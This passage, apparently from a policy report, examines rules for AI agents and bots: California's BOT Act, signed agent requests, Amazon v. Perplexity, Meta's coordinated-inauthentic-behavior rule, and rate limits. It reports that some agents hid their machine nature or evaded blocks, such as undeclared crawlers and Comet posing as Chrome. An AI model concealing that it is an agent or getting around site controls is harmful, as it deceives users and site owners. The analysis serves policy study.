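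The operator may also live abroad, which limits what even the federal government can do. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had acted against the Kremlin-backed bot farm behind the "Sue Williamson" account. It had seized two internet domains that the operators used to set up email addresses for their fake accounts, and had searched 968 accounts on X, which X then suspended. This disrupted the operation but did not bring the people behind it before an American court, and a state attorney general has fewer investigators and no intelligence agencies.

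Location is a problem even for operators who want to comply. The BOT Act protects people in California, but *I Am Robot* (2019), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, observes that it is often difficult or impossible to know where someone is online. A company willing to disclose can avoid the problem by disclosing to everyone, but one that doesn't want to could claim it didn't know that the people it deceived were in California.

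### The enforcement record in California

California's attorney general can use the state's unfair competition law to seek up to $2,500 per violation of the BOT Act, according to Perkins Coie. Suppose hiding an agent earns an operator an extra $100 per customer, and each deceived customer counts as one violation. The fines outweigh the gain only if the operator expects to be fined for more than 4 percent of the customers it deceives. Even that rate may be hard to reach, because few customers will know they have been deceived, and fewer will report it.

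Any penalties California has imposed under the act since July 2019 have attracted very little notice. Investigations and warning letters can end without publicity, so the state may have taken action that isn't publicly known. But legislators planned for little enforcement. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the state's Department of Justice to spend tens of thousands of dollars on investigating and prosecuting violations, which ABTL took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year.

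Assembly Bill 410, the failed 2025 attempt to widen the act, would have let district attorneys, county counsels, and city attorneys and prosecutors sue, as well as the attorney general, according to a California Legislature analysis. It would also have set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. In the example above, that penalty would outweigh the gain only if the operator expected to pay in more than 10 percent of cases. Allowing more officials to sue might have raised that share by increasing the number of cases. The bill would also have repealed the clause that frees service providers of online platforms from any duty under the act, which might have drawn in the companies with the best evidence. Since then the legislature has addressed chatbots one use at a time, most recently in a law on customer service chatbots that was added to the statutes in September 2026, according to CalMatters'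 *AB 1609* (2026).

### Voluntary compliance

Disclosure rules have mostly depended on companies' willingness to follow them. The broadest evidence on agents comes from Staufer and colleagues, who found that 21 of 30 prominent agents had no documented practice of disclosing themselves. Some of the 21 may do so without documenting it, since the researchers read public material but did not test the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The survey ended in December 2025, seven months before Article 50 applied, so it cannot show whether the EU's fines have changed anything.

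Some of the concealment was plainly deliberate. Browser Use, a product that lets AI models operate a web browser, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement for 16 of the 30 agents about how they treat CAPTCHAs, robots.txt or website access in general.

Robots.txt provides a longer record of whether software follows voluntary rules. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up websites and observed whether AI companies' crawlers followed the file's instructions. They studied 24 names under which AI crawlers identify themselves or receive instructions, and could observe the behavior of eight. Seven obeyed, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, did not. Some AI-powered apps also ignored the file.

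Seven of eight complied with a polite request, but a crawler that poses as an ordinary Chrome browser would not appear under any of the 24 names. The web security company Cloudflare has reported that Perplexity, which publishes the names of its official crawlers, also used undeclared ones with generic identifiers to evade blocks. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs for 40 days while varying the instructions in robots.txt. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

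Even where crawlers obey robots.txt, it helps only site owners who know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of it. Most did not trust AI companies to respect it once they learned what it was.

### Why operators hide

Sellers have a strong reason to hide an agent, because disclosure can drive buyers away. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either human workers or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, its purchase rate fell by almost 80 percent.

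Customers bought less when the bot was disclosed, even though the offer and conversation were otherwise similar, and they rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. These effects were smaller when disclosure came later. The European Commission wants the notice before the first exchange, when it protects people best and probably costs sellers most.

The size of the effect varies. The experiment dates from 2019, and people have since become much more used to talking to AI. Wu and colleagues review research in which disclosure made people view brands less favorably, particularly when AI had replaced human labor entirely, and made people feel less "heard" by a message once they knew that AI had written it. But they cite a study of voice cloning in which disclosure did not always reduce trust. Disclosure interferes little with an agent that books a table for its owner,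 but it defeats the purpose of one that poses as a neighbor to discuss a ballot measure.

Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between disclosing and hiding. In it, a platform requires creators to label AI-generated content, detects only some of those who don't, and penalizes the ones it detects. Viewers value labeled content less, and they value it less still if the platform exposes a creator who failed to label it. A simplified version of the creator's decision compares the two costs. Let F be what a creator loses by using the label, K the trust lost on exposure, p the platform's penalty and β the chance of detection. Hiding pays when

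β × (K + p) < F.

If a label costs a creator $20 per post and getting caught without one costs $30 in lost trust, a platform that detects one in ten undisclosed posts must set the penalty above $170 to make disclosure worthwhile. If it detects one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $1,970. Weak detection therefore requires penalties that will look grossly unfair in individual cases, and some of the people who pay them will be innocent.

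In the full model, a disclosure requirement is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to produce. As AI improves, the platform's best policy shifts from strict deterrence to catching only some offenders, and finally to no enforcement. Labels then put viewers off good content, so the platform earns less from it. Creators as a group are worse off under disclosure even where the platform gains.

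The model describes creators who publish content for advertising revenue, so it only loosely fits an agent that bargains with a buyer. It also assumes that the platform seeks only profit, while a legislature may want to protect people from deception even at some cost. The result still matters to legislators because they depend on platforms to detect hidden agents, and it gives a reason to expect platforms to lose interest in detection as AI improves.

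### Signed requests

Because hidden agents are hard to catch, some engineers have focused on letting honest agents prove their identity. An agent credential is a cryptographic proof that a visit or message comes from a named agent or operator. The best-developed kind for websites is Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that builds on an existing method for signing web requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent uses the same signing method and was the only product in the survey by Staufer and colleagues that signed its requests.

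Suppose a shopping agent wants to open a page on a hardware store's website. The exchange works roughly as follows.

1. The agent's maker creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a short text that contains the name of the store's site, the time, an expiry time a few minutes later and an identifier for the key. It then uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of characters that depends on both the key and the text.
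3. The agent sends its page request together with these details, the signature and the location of the maker's public key.
4. The store's server obtains the public key, reconstructs the text from the request and checks the signature against it. If anyone has altered a signed detail or used a different private key, the check fails.
5. The server confirms that the signature names its own site and has not expired. A thief who copies the signature therefore cannot use it at another store or the next day.
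6. The store decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

Any program can send the same user-agent string as Chrome, so the string doesn't prove what sent the request. Nobody can forge a cryptographic signature without the private key, but a valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the key. It doesn't show that the agent will behave well or that its user authorized the purchase, and a fraudster can register a new domain and publish a key there within minutes. Signatures let a store attach a reputation to a stable name, but a newly created name has no reputation yet.

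A missing signature proves very little, because people using ordinary browsers, old but harmless crawlers, agents whose makers have not adopted the standard and agents in disguise all send none. Suppose people make 940,000 of a site's 1,000,000 visits and agents make the other 60,000, half of them signed. Agents then account for 30,000 of the 970,000 unsigned visits, or about 3 percent, compared with 6 percent of all visits. The lack of a signature is therefore weak evidence that a visitor is human. It would be suspicious only if nearly all honest visitors carried some proof, including people, who would then need personhood credentials.

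Signing also makes an agent easier to block. A store that doesn't want agents can shut out every signed one with a single rule, while disguised agents still get in, so the system can end up penalizing agents for identifying themselves. Makers will sign if sites give signed agents something in return, such as faster access or fewer CAPTCHAs. The AI AGENT Act would create a similar incentive by law, requiring large platforms to admit authorized agents.

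### Credentials that lead back to a person

A signature from an agent's maker does not identify the agent's user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up. An investigator could then learn whom to contact after an incident, much as a tail number leads to an airplane's owner.

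South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, went further, describing credentials that record what a user has allowed an agent to do. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and lists the agent's permissions. The design extends existing protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. In the Facebook Marketplace case, such a token might have allowed Muse to answer questions about the keyboard but not to give out Matt Robb's address. Facebook could then have blocked the message with the address, and the buyer could have confirmed that Muse was acting for Robb. The drawback is reduced privacy, because every site that checks such a credential may learn who the user is, unless the system hides the user's name until something goes wrong.

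Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, tried a much simpler way to link each agent to a person. People were supposed only to read posts. An agent registered through the site's programming interface and received a code, which its owner then posted from an X account to claim the agent. Anyone could see which X account was linked to each agent.

That link was useful, but it ended at an X account, which may itself be a bot or belong to someone using a false name. The security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), found that the site's database was open to outsiders. It listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site did not check whether an "agent" was AI, so a person could post as one with a simple script. The database also exposed the secret keys agents used to log in, so a stranger could have posted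 under any agent's name. Until Moltbook fixed the leak, its records could not reliably show who had written a post.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In its dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser, Amazon tried a different way to punish undisclosed agents, suing under the law against computer hacking. Detection was not the main obstacle, since Amazon knew that Comet was shopping on its site. It also knew who made Comet and could sue the maker in an American court.

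On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent Perplexity's chief executive a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, saying that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store. He demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents there covertly. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agents and stop disguising Comet as a Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user inherits that user's permissions.

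Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Concealment is not one of these elements, so Amazon's allegation that Comet failed to identify itself could matter only as part of the argument that the access was unauthorized.

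On March 9, 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

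The appeals court then vacated the order on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges understood "access" to mean entering a computer system and read the statute as applying to people, not tools. They concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly.

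Amazon had relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which a company that combined people's social media accounts lost under the CFAA. The court distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without passing through a user's machine. The judges also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm, and they considered its claim that the agent might not choose the best product or price weak and abstract. Digital rights groups had supported Perplexity's position on the statutes. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the court drew on a brief from EFF, Mozilla and others that explained the technology. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the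 hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's warning that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The ruling concerns only a temporary order and two hacking statutes, so Amazon may still win the case on other grounds. The judges also left open whether a company would be liable if its agent were more autonomous or its servers communicated directly with the website.

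That last point may encourage the wrong design. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, so its requests don't pass through the user's computer. Under the court's reasoning, OpenAI faces more risk than Perplexity, although ChatGPT Agent signs its requests and Amazon accuses Perplexity's Comet of posing as Chrome. A maker that wants to avoid hacking claims now has a reason to run its agent on the customer's computer, where its traffic is hardest to tell from the customer's own. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would reduce this difference in risk because it applies regardless of whose computer sends the request, but Amazon would have to persuade the government to sue.

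Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping features. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, a commercial complaint that disclosure would not resolve. It wants agents to identify themselves so that it can decide whether to let them in.

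The block shows that a large company can sometimes recognize an undeclared agent and exclude it without going to court. Smaller sites will find that harder. The contract theory also has a weakness. According to the message that Muse's users received, access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". But those customers chose to use the agent, and Amazon presumably doesn't want to sue them. To hold the agent's maker responsible, Amazon will probably have to show that the maker accepted the same conditions or wrongfully caused Amazon's customers to break them.

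## Rules against coordinated deception

Rules against coordinated deception apply to people who secretly control many accounts and make them look independent, whether the posts come from AI agents, scripts or employees. Unlike a disclosure mandate, such a rule can be enforced without showing that software runs an account. The leading example is Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), which the company introduced in 2018 and has revised several times since.

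### What Meta's rule forbids

According to François and douek, Facebook nearly called the offense "coordinated inauthentic activity" but chose "coordinated inauthentic behavior" because it preferred the abbreviation CIB to CIA. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, set out the 2019 version of the rule in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. He argued that most of what deceptive campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if genuine supporters had posted it. The rule prohibited hiding who was behind a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it was, or evading enforcement.

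Facebook's 2019 penalties depended on who ran the campaign. If a private group targeted its own country and fake accounts were central to the operation, Facebook removed every account, page and group directly involved. If a foreign actor ran the campaign, or a government aimed it at its own citizens, Facebook also removed everything else the people and organizations behind it had on the platform. It permanently banned organizations that existed mainly to run such campaigns. Spam and fake engagement that did not rely mainly on fake accounts could bring as little as a warning.

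The current text, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, differs in several ways.

| Element | 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be coordinated | Accounts and pages that work together | A network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under the control of the same people |
| What must be false | Fake accounts are central to the operation | False identities are central, and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem genuine |
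| Foreign operations | A foreign actor tries to manipulate another country's debate | The operators are in a different country from their audience |
| Government operations | As severe as foreign ones | No separate category |
| Real accounts | Facebook removes those directly involved | Meta removes those directly involved but may spare uninvolved communities |

The operator whose 1,000 agents pose as local residents breaks both versions of the rule. Openly labeled agents comply with both, as do the hospital workers from the union meeting, who use their own accounts.

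Meta has also dropped a clause that limited CIB to operations that "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Investigators therefore no longer have to decide whether a network's subject is political, so the rule depends less on content. Meta removed deception about a post's popularity from the policy's list of offenses, and presumably leaves most fake engagement to its spam rules.

The new test for foreign operations is easier to apply because locating an operator is simpler than finding out whom the operator works for. But it can give odd results. An Ohio firm that secretly runs fake accounts posing as Ohioans for a foreign government would count as domestic, while a group of exiles who use a network of false names to reach people at home and hide from the government they fled could count as foreign interference.

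Meta removes real accounts because the person running the fake accounts usually has a real one too, and could use it to rebuild the network. Meta says taking down the whole network makes it harder for the people behind it to come back. François and douek give the example of Roger Stone, a political operative whose own account Facebook removed for its ties to a CIB network. The current policy tries to limit harm to bystanders. If an operator has taken over a genuine patients' group, for example, Meta may remove the operator and leave the group alone.

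### How researchers find coordination

Outside researchers cannot compare login records and devices as Meta can, so they look for accounts whose public activity is too similar to be a coincidence. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for doing this.

1. Choose a kind of activity that independent people would be unlikely to share, such as resharing the same obscure posts.
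2. List what each account shared, and drop accounts that shared too little to judge.
3. Give more weight to rare items. Two people who both share a famous photograph have little in common, but two who share the same ten unknown ones might.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
6. Find the clusters of linked accounts and inspect them by hand.

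Suppose a researcher collects the posts reshared by 10,000 accounts that discuss Measure 4, the ballot measure said to threaten the county hospital. The table shows four of the posts and which of three accounts reshared each one. A post's weight is log₁₀(10,000/n), where n is the number of accounts that reshared it.

| Post | Accounts that reshared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
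| Newspaper article | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nurse's letter | 100 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entry on a little-known blog | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Television clip | 1,000 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each account becomes a list of numbers, with the post's weight if the account reshared it and zero if not. That gives A = (1, 2, 3, 0), B = (0, 2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 0, 0, 1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

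similarity(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 0 if two accounts have nothing in common and 1 if their lists are proportional. For A and B, the top of the fraction is 4 + 9 = 13 and the bottom is √14 × √14 = 14, so the similarity is 0.93. For A and C, and also for B and C, it is 1 ÷ (√14 × √2), or 0.19. A threshold of 0.8 would link only A and B. If every post had the same weight, the similarity would be 0.67 for A and B and 0.41 for the other two pairs, so the weighting widens the gap between the suspicious pair and the others.

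Three posts per account would be far too few in practice. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in Syria that disinformation campaigns had targeted, Pacheco and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the most similar 0.5 percent of links between accounts. They found one cluster spreading messages against the White Helmets and another spreading messages in their favor. Keeping a fixed percentage of the most similar links always produces suspects, even if nobody is coordinating.

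### False links

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. If two independent accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of looking coordinated, the method will produce about 50 false links, which could implicate as many as 100 innocent people. With a million accounts, it would produce about 500,000 false links.

Looking for clusters instead of single links removes most of these errors. If 50 chance links occur at random among 10,000 accounts, the probability that some three accounts are all linked to one another is less than one in a million. But that calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. Hospital workers who follow the same union reshare the same posts for the same reason, and 1,000 of them could produce up to 499,500 links in one dense cluster. A group of 1,000 agents under one operator would look the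 same, so a larger sample or a stricter threshold would not distinguish the agents from the workers.

Another kind of error arises because very active accounts can look similar by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimated how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how much each posts and how popular each item is. They simulated accounts that drew items at random from the pool of everything shared, and counted how often a simulated pair was at least as similar as the real pair. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500.

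A fixed threshold is therefore unfair to very active users. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that figure less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 percent of the time for the more active pair.

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine collections of accounts that a platform had attributed to information operations, mixed with other accounts that posted on related topics. The best version ranked an operation's account above a comparison account about 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was essentially perfect on a Venezuelan operation but worse than guessing on one of the Iranian ones. About half of the 9,822 accounts in the operations had shared too little for the method to score them.

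This is too weak to justify suspending anyone without other evidence. The simulation also assumes that independent people choose items regardless of their interests. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap it flags may therefore come from shared interests.

### Content as evidence

Meta says it enforces its rule without regard to content or ideology, but outside researchers mostly compare reshared posts, hashtags, links and images, which are all content. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) describes linking accounts to each other when they post on the same topics or narratives, though the study itself used hashtags. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) includes methods that compare the wording of posts.

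According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook said in 2021 that content "isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation because real people unwittingly share memes that operators made. That is true of a single post, but less true of a hundred accounts that post the same thirty unusual sentences in the same order. Even such matches may be innocent. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites generate identical messages, and that similar content alone is not evidence of coordination.

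The similarity formula compares what accounts reshare without judging whether it is right, much as a plagiarism checker compares two essays. If A and B had instead reshared equally popular posts in favor of Measure 4, their similarity would still be 0.93. Enforcing the rule therefore involves looking at what accounts say, but the opinion they express is not the violation.

However, the weights can put small movements at a disadvantage. Suppose two strangers support the same cause. Each reshares the cause's two main posts, plus two unrelated news stories that the other doesn't share, each with a weight of 1. If the cause is popular and its posts also have a weight of 1, the strangers' similarity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the cause is obscure and its posts have a weight of 3, their similarity is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. Neither pair coordinated, but a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the supporters of the obscure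 cause.

Content also matters when a person inspects the clusters. Pacheco and colleagues recommend examining what the accounts posted to judge whether a group is malicious, and a reviewer's political views could influence that judgment. One rule in Meta's policy is also an outright exception, because it depends on who is speaking and what they say and doesn't require a hidden identity. It forbids governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from using their official accounts to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state.

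Some coordination can be detected without looking at what accounts post. Pacheco and colleagues searched for Twitter accounts that had used the same user name at different times. One group of six accounts had shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. The group had no consistent opinion for a content rule to target, but the shared names were evidence of coordination.

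### Rally Forge and Turning Point Action

The rule is hardest to apply to domestic campaigns, because they usually involve real citizens. In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative US youth organization, was paying teenagers to post political messages. The posts were often identical, and some made false claims about COVID-19 and electoral fraud, according to CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* (2020). The teenagers used their own accounts and did not say whom they were working for, according to KVIA's *Twitter and Facebook shut down accounts*. The organization's field director called the effort "sincere political activism conducted by real people".

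Facebook first removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules on multiple accounts, and Twitter removed others for platform manipulation and spam. In October Facebook announced that it had found a coordinated inauthentic behavior network run by Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for Turning Point Action and a pro-hunting group. Facebook removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts and banned the firm permanently, according to Axios' *Facebook removes inauthentic campaign linked to Turning Point USA* (2020). It acknowledged that the Post's reporting had led it to the network.

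Facebook gave most of the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose report *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) found that about a dozen of the 196 Facebook profiles clearly belonged to real people, including leaders of Rally Forge and the hunting group. The rest were a mix of fake accounts and real ones that appeared to belong to the paid commenters, several under the names of Arizona students. Some of the fake accounts used AI-generated faces. Accounts posing as conservatives or liberals commented on political posts, and some later switched to praising trophy hunting.

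Both sides were partly right. The students were real and may have believed everything they wrote, but the man with the computer-generated face did not exist. Facebook's rule applied to the students because their network also relied on fake identities. If Rally Forge had hired only students who used their own names, the CIB rule as written would not have applied, although readers would still not have known that someone was paying for the comments. A duty to disclose payment would fit that case better than a ban on false identities.

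Meta has continued to act against domestic networks. According to its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), it removed one that operated in and targeted Romania. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes domestic activity in Pakistan that made wide use of AI.

### Campaigns, fans and protest movements

Critics object that much ordinary politics is coordinated. Shannon McGregor's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (2020) made this point in Wired after the Turning Point removals. K-pop fans also coordinated in June 2020, when they flooded hashtags such as #whitelivesmatter with music videos to drown out far-right posts, according to Coda Story. News reports claimed that they and TikTok users had also reserved hundreds of thousands of tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. The campaign boasted of more than a million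 requests, but far fewer people came. It's unclear how many of the requests were fake.

Coordination alone does not violate Meta's rule. A violation also requires false identities, which protects fans, unions, churches and campaign volunteers who post from their own accounts. This is a good defense of the rule, but it is less reassuring about enforcement, because software can measure similarity much more easily than it can check identities.

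In one day of tweets before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts that all called for stricter gun control. The tweets came from Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever there was a fatal shooting. Their method had correctly detected coordination, but an enforcement team that treated the cluster as a bot farm could have silenced 404 people who had chosen to take part.

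AI agents make this arrangement more powerful. Suppose 400 supporters let a campaign's agent write and post from their accounts, with a different message for each one. The people are real and have agreed to it, so Meta's rule probably doesn't apply. Yet the public would see 400 apparently independent opinions that came from one operator, which is the harm Schroeder and colleagues feared from swarms. A rule that covered this would have to require the supporters to disclose the agent, because a ban on coordination would also catch the union.

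Platforms sometimes restrict real movements by mistake. In the fall of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the No Kings protest coalition, the campaign of Brazil's President Lula and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Whatever rules the systems were applying, a wrongful restriction harms a protest coalition or a campaign far more in the weeks before an election than at other times, even if it wins an appeal.

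### Who decides what is inauthentic

In her 2020 essay, summarized by the Berkman Klein Center, douek argued that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree". She wrote that hardly anything online is entirely authentic, since most people who post are trying to game the algorithms in some way, and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity. A person who posts under a pen name is less authentic than one who uses a legal name, and an employee who praises their company without saying they work there may be less authentic than either.

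Facebook admitted that the boundary between acceptable and deceptive behavior was unclear. In 2020 Gleicher promised in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* to help people understand the gray areas. One difficulty was that people abroad who posted about American politics only to draw visitors to ad-filled pages looked at first glance like a political operation. François and douek note that Facebook planned a series of these reports but had published no others a year later.

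François and douek also found that the large platforms classified the same campaigns differently. Twitter's archive of information operations covered only those it could attribute to a state, so it did not include the Rally Forge network. A spam-like network based in China appeared in Twitter's archive and Google's bulletins, but Facebook did not list it as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Google had never precisely defined its own category, and TikTok used the term CIB without explaining it. François and douek conclude that these decisions are subjective judgments, not technical findings. But the lists record what each platform chose to disclose, and a platform may have removed a network without listing it.

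Meta's current wording partly answers douek. Whether a person exists is a question of fact, and investigators found the face of "Jason Hoshizaki", one of Rally Forge's characters, on a website that supplies AI-generated portraits. If Meta looks only for networks of invented people under common control, it no longer needs to judge how sincere each pen name is. But it still has to decide whether false identities are "central" to an operation and whether the operation is "particularly sophisticated". Two honest investigators could disagree about a campaign with 30 fake accounts and 300 real ones.

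*Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, a theoretical paper on identifying who commissions manipulation campaigns, proposes defining them by manipulative intent instead of inauthenticity. That definition may suit researchers who compare campaigns after the fact, but it would make a poor rule for a platform, because intent is harder to prove than a false name and every political campaign intends to change people's minds.

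### Real people who spread a campaign

The most serious objection is that a successful campaign may stop needing fake accounts. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, Starbird, Arif and Wilson of the University of Washington examined three cases: Russian trolls in American political debates on Twitter, the campaign against the White Helmets, and conspiracy theories about events such as terrorist attacks. In all three, sincere people spread the material alongside the organized operators or instead of them. Over time, many came to treat spreading it as part of their identity and put its symbols and hashtags in their profiles.

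Operators influenced the crowd and also repeated messages they picked up from it. Starbird and colleagues concluded that a CIB policy would struggle with an established campaign, because there might be little hidden coordination left to find. Jakub Kalenský, writing for Disinfo Portal, added that a rule based only on coordination and authenticity shows operators that they can avoid it by recruiting real people.

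Starbird and colleagues tentatively suggested that platforms judge a whole campaign by its strategic purpose, and remove or limit its content even when a sincere person shares it. Kalenský wanted platforms to consider content and intention too. Starbird and colleagues recognized that platforms would then act against real activists and could conflict with freedom of speech. That harm seems too great in most cases. Under this rule, a voter who sincerely repeats the claim about the county hospital could lose a post because a stranger planted the claim, while a neighbor who arrived at it independently could keep the same words online. Platforms would also have to trace where an idea began, which is difficult when operators and activists copy one another.

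Facebook adopted a narrower approach in 2021. Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that the company would extend its methods against CIB to similar campaigns that did not involve impersonation. Meta lists a September 2021 announcement about "new types of harmful networks." Under this approach, Facebook could remove a network of real people if they worked together to break its other rules, such as those on hate speech. Sincere supporters of an ordinary cause would not be removed as long as they obeyed those rules. But in a hate speech case, the decision to remove a network would depend on the content of its members' posts.

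## Limits on the number of accounts and the rate of posting

Openly labeled AI agents comply with disclosure mandates and rules against false identities, but large numbers of them can still do harm. A limit on scale restricts how many accounts an operator may run or how much those accounts may post, even when every message is lawful and true.

### Harm from volume

Suppose 200 residents comment on a county's page about Measure 4, and a visitor reads 50 comments chosen at random. If an operator's agents add 1,800 comments, the visitor will read only about five from residents. Labels on the agents' comments would let a careful visitor skip them, but the residents' comments would still be hard to find. Schroeder and colleagues warn that readers and ranking algorithms may respond to so many comments by relying on follower counts and existing fame, which would shrink the audience for ordinary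 people.

High posting volume also takes up readers' time. An agent that submits an encyclopedia article every half hour produces 48 a day. If a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check each one, that makes 16 hours of work a day, or two hours each for eight volunteers, even if every article is accurate. A journalist harassed with 500 critical messages in an hour may likewise have no single unlawful message to report. Schroeder and colleagues expect some targets to withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that a swarm wrote the messages.

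### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, a program or a network address can take in a given period. The server counts requests, refuses any beyond the cap, and resets the count when the period ends. It doesn't have to read the messages or guess whether software wrote them.

The effect of a rate limit depends heavily on the period it covers. Wikipedia normally limits its bots to 20 edits a minute, which allows 28,800 a day. The agent with its 48 articles never comes near that limit, because it works at a human pace without stopping. A cap of five new articles a day would stop it, and few people would ever reach the cap.

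An operator can also get around a rate limit by adding accounts. If each account may post 100 times a day, an operator who wants a million daily posts needs 10,000 accounts, and lowering the limit to ten raises that number to 100,000. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the platform controls new accounts. Setting limits per network address doesn't solve the problem, because students in a dormitory may share one address while an operator rents thousands.

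### Account caps and the BOTS Act

To cap accounts per person, a platform must know which accounts belong to the same person. Ticket sellers have faced this problem for years. Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025) reports that, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the broker Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. The accounts bought an average of 5.6 tickets each, and the limit was six, so a seller checking them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

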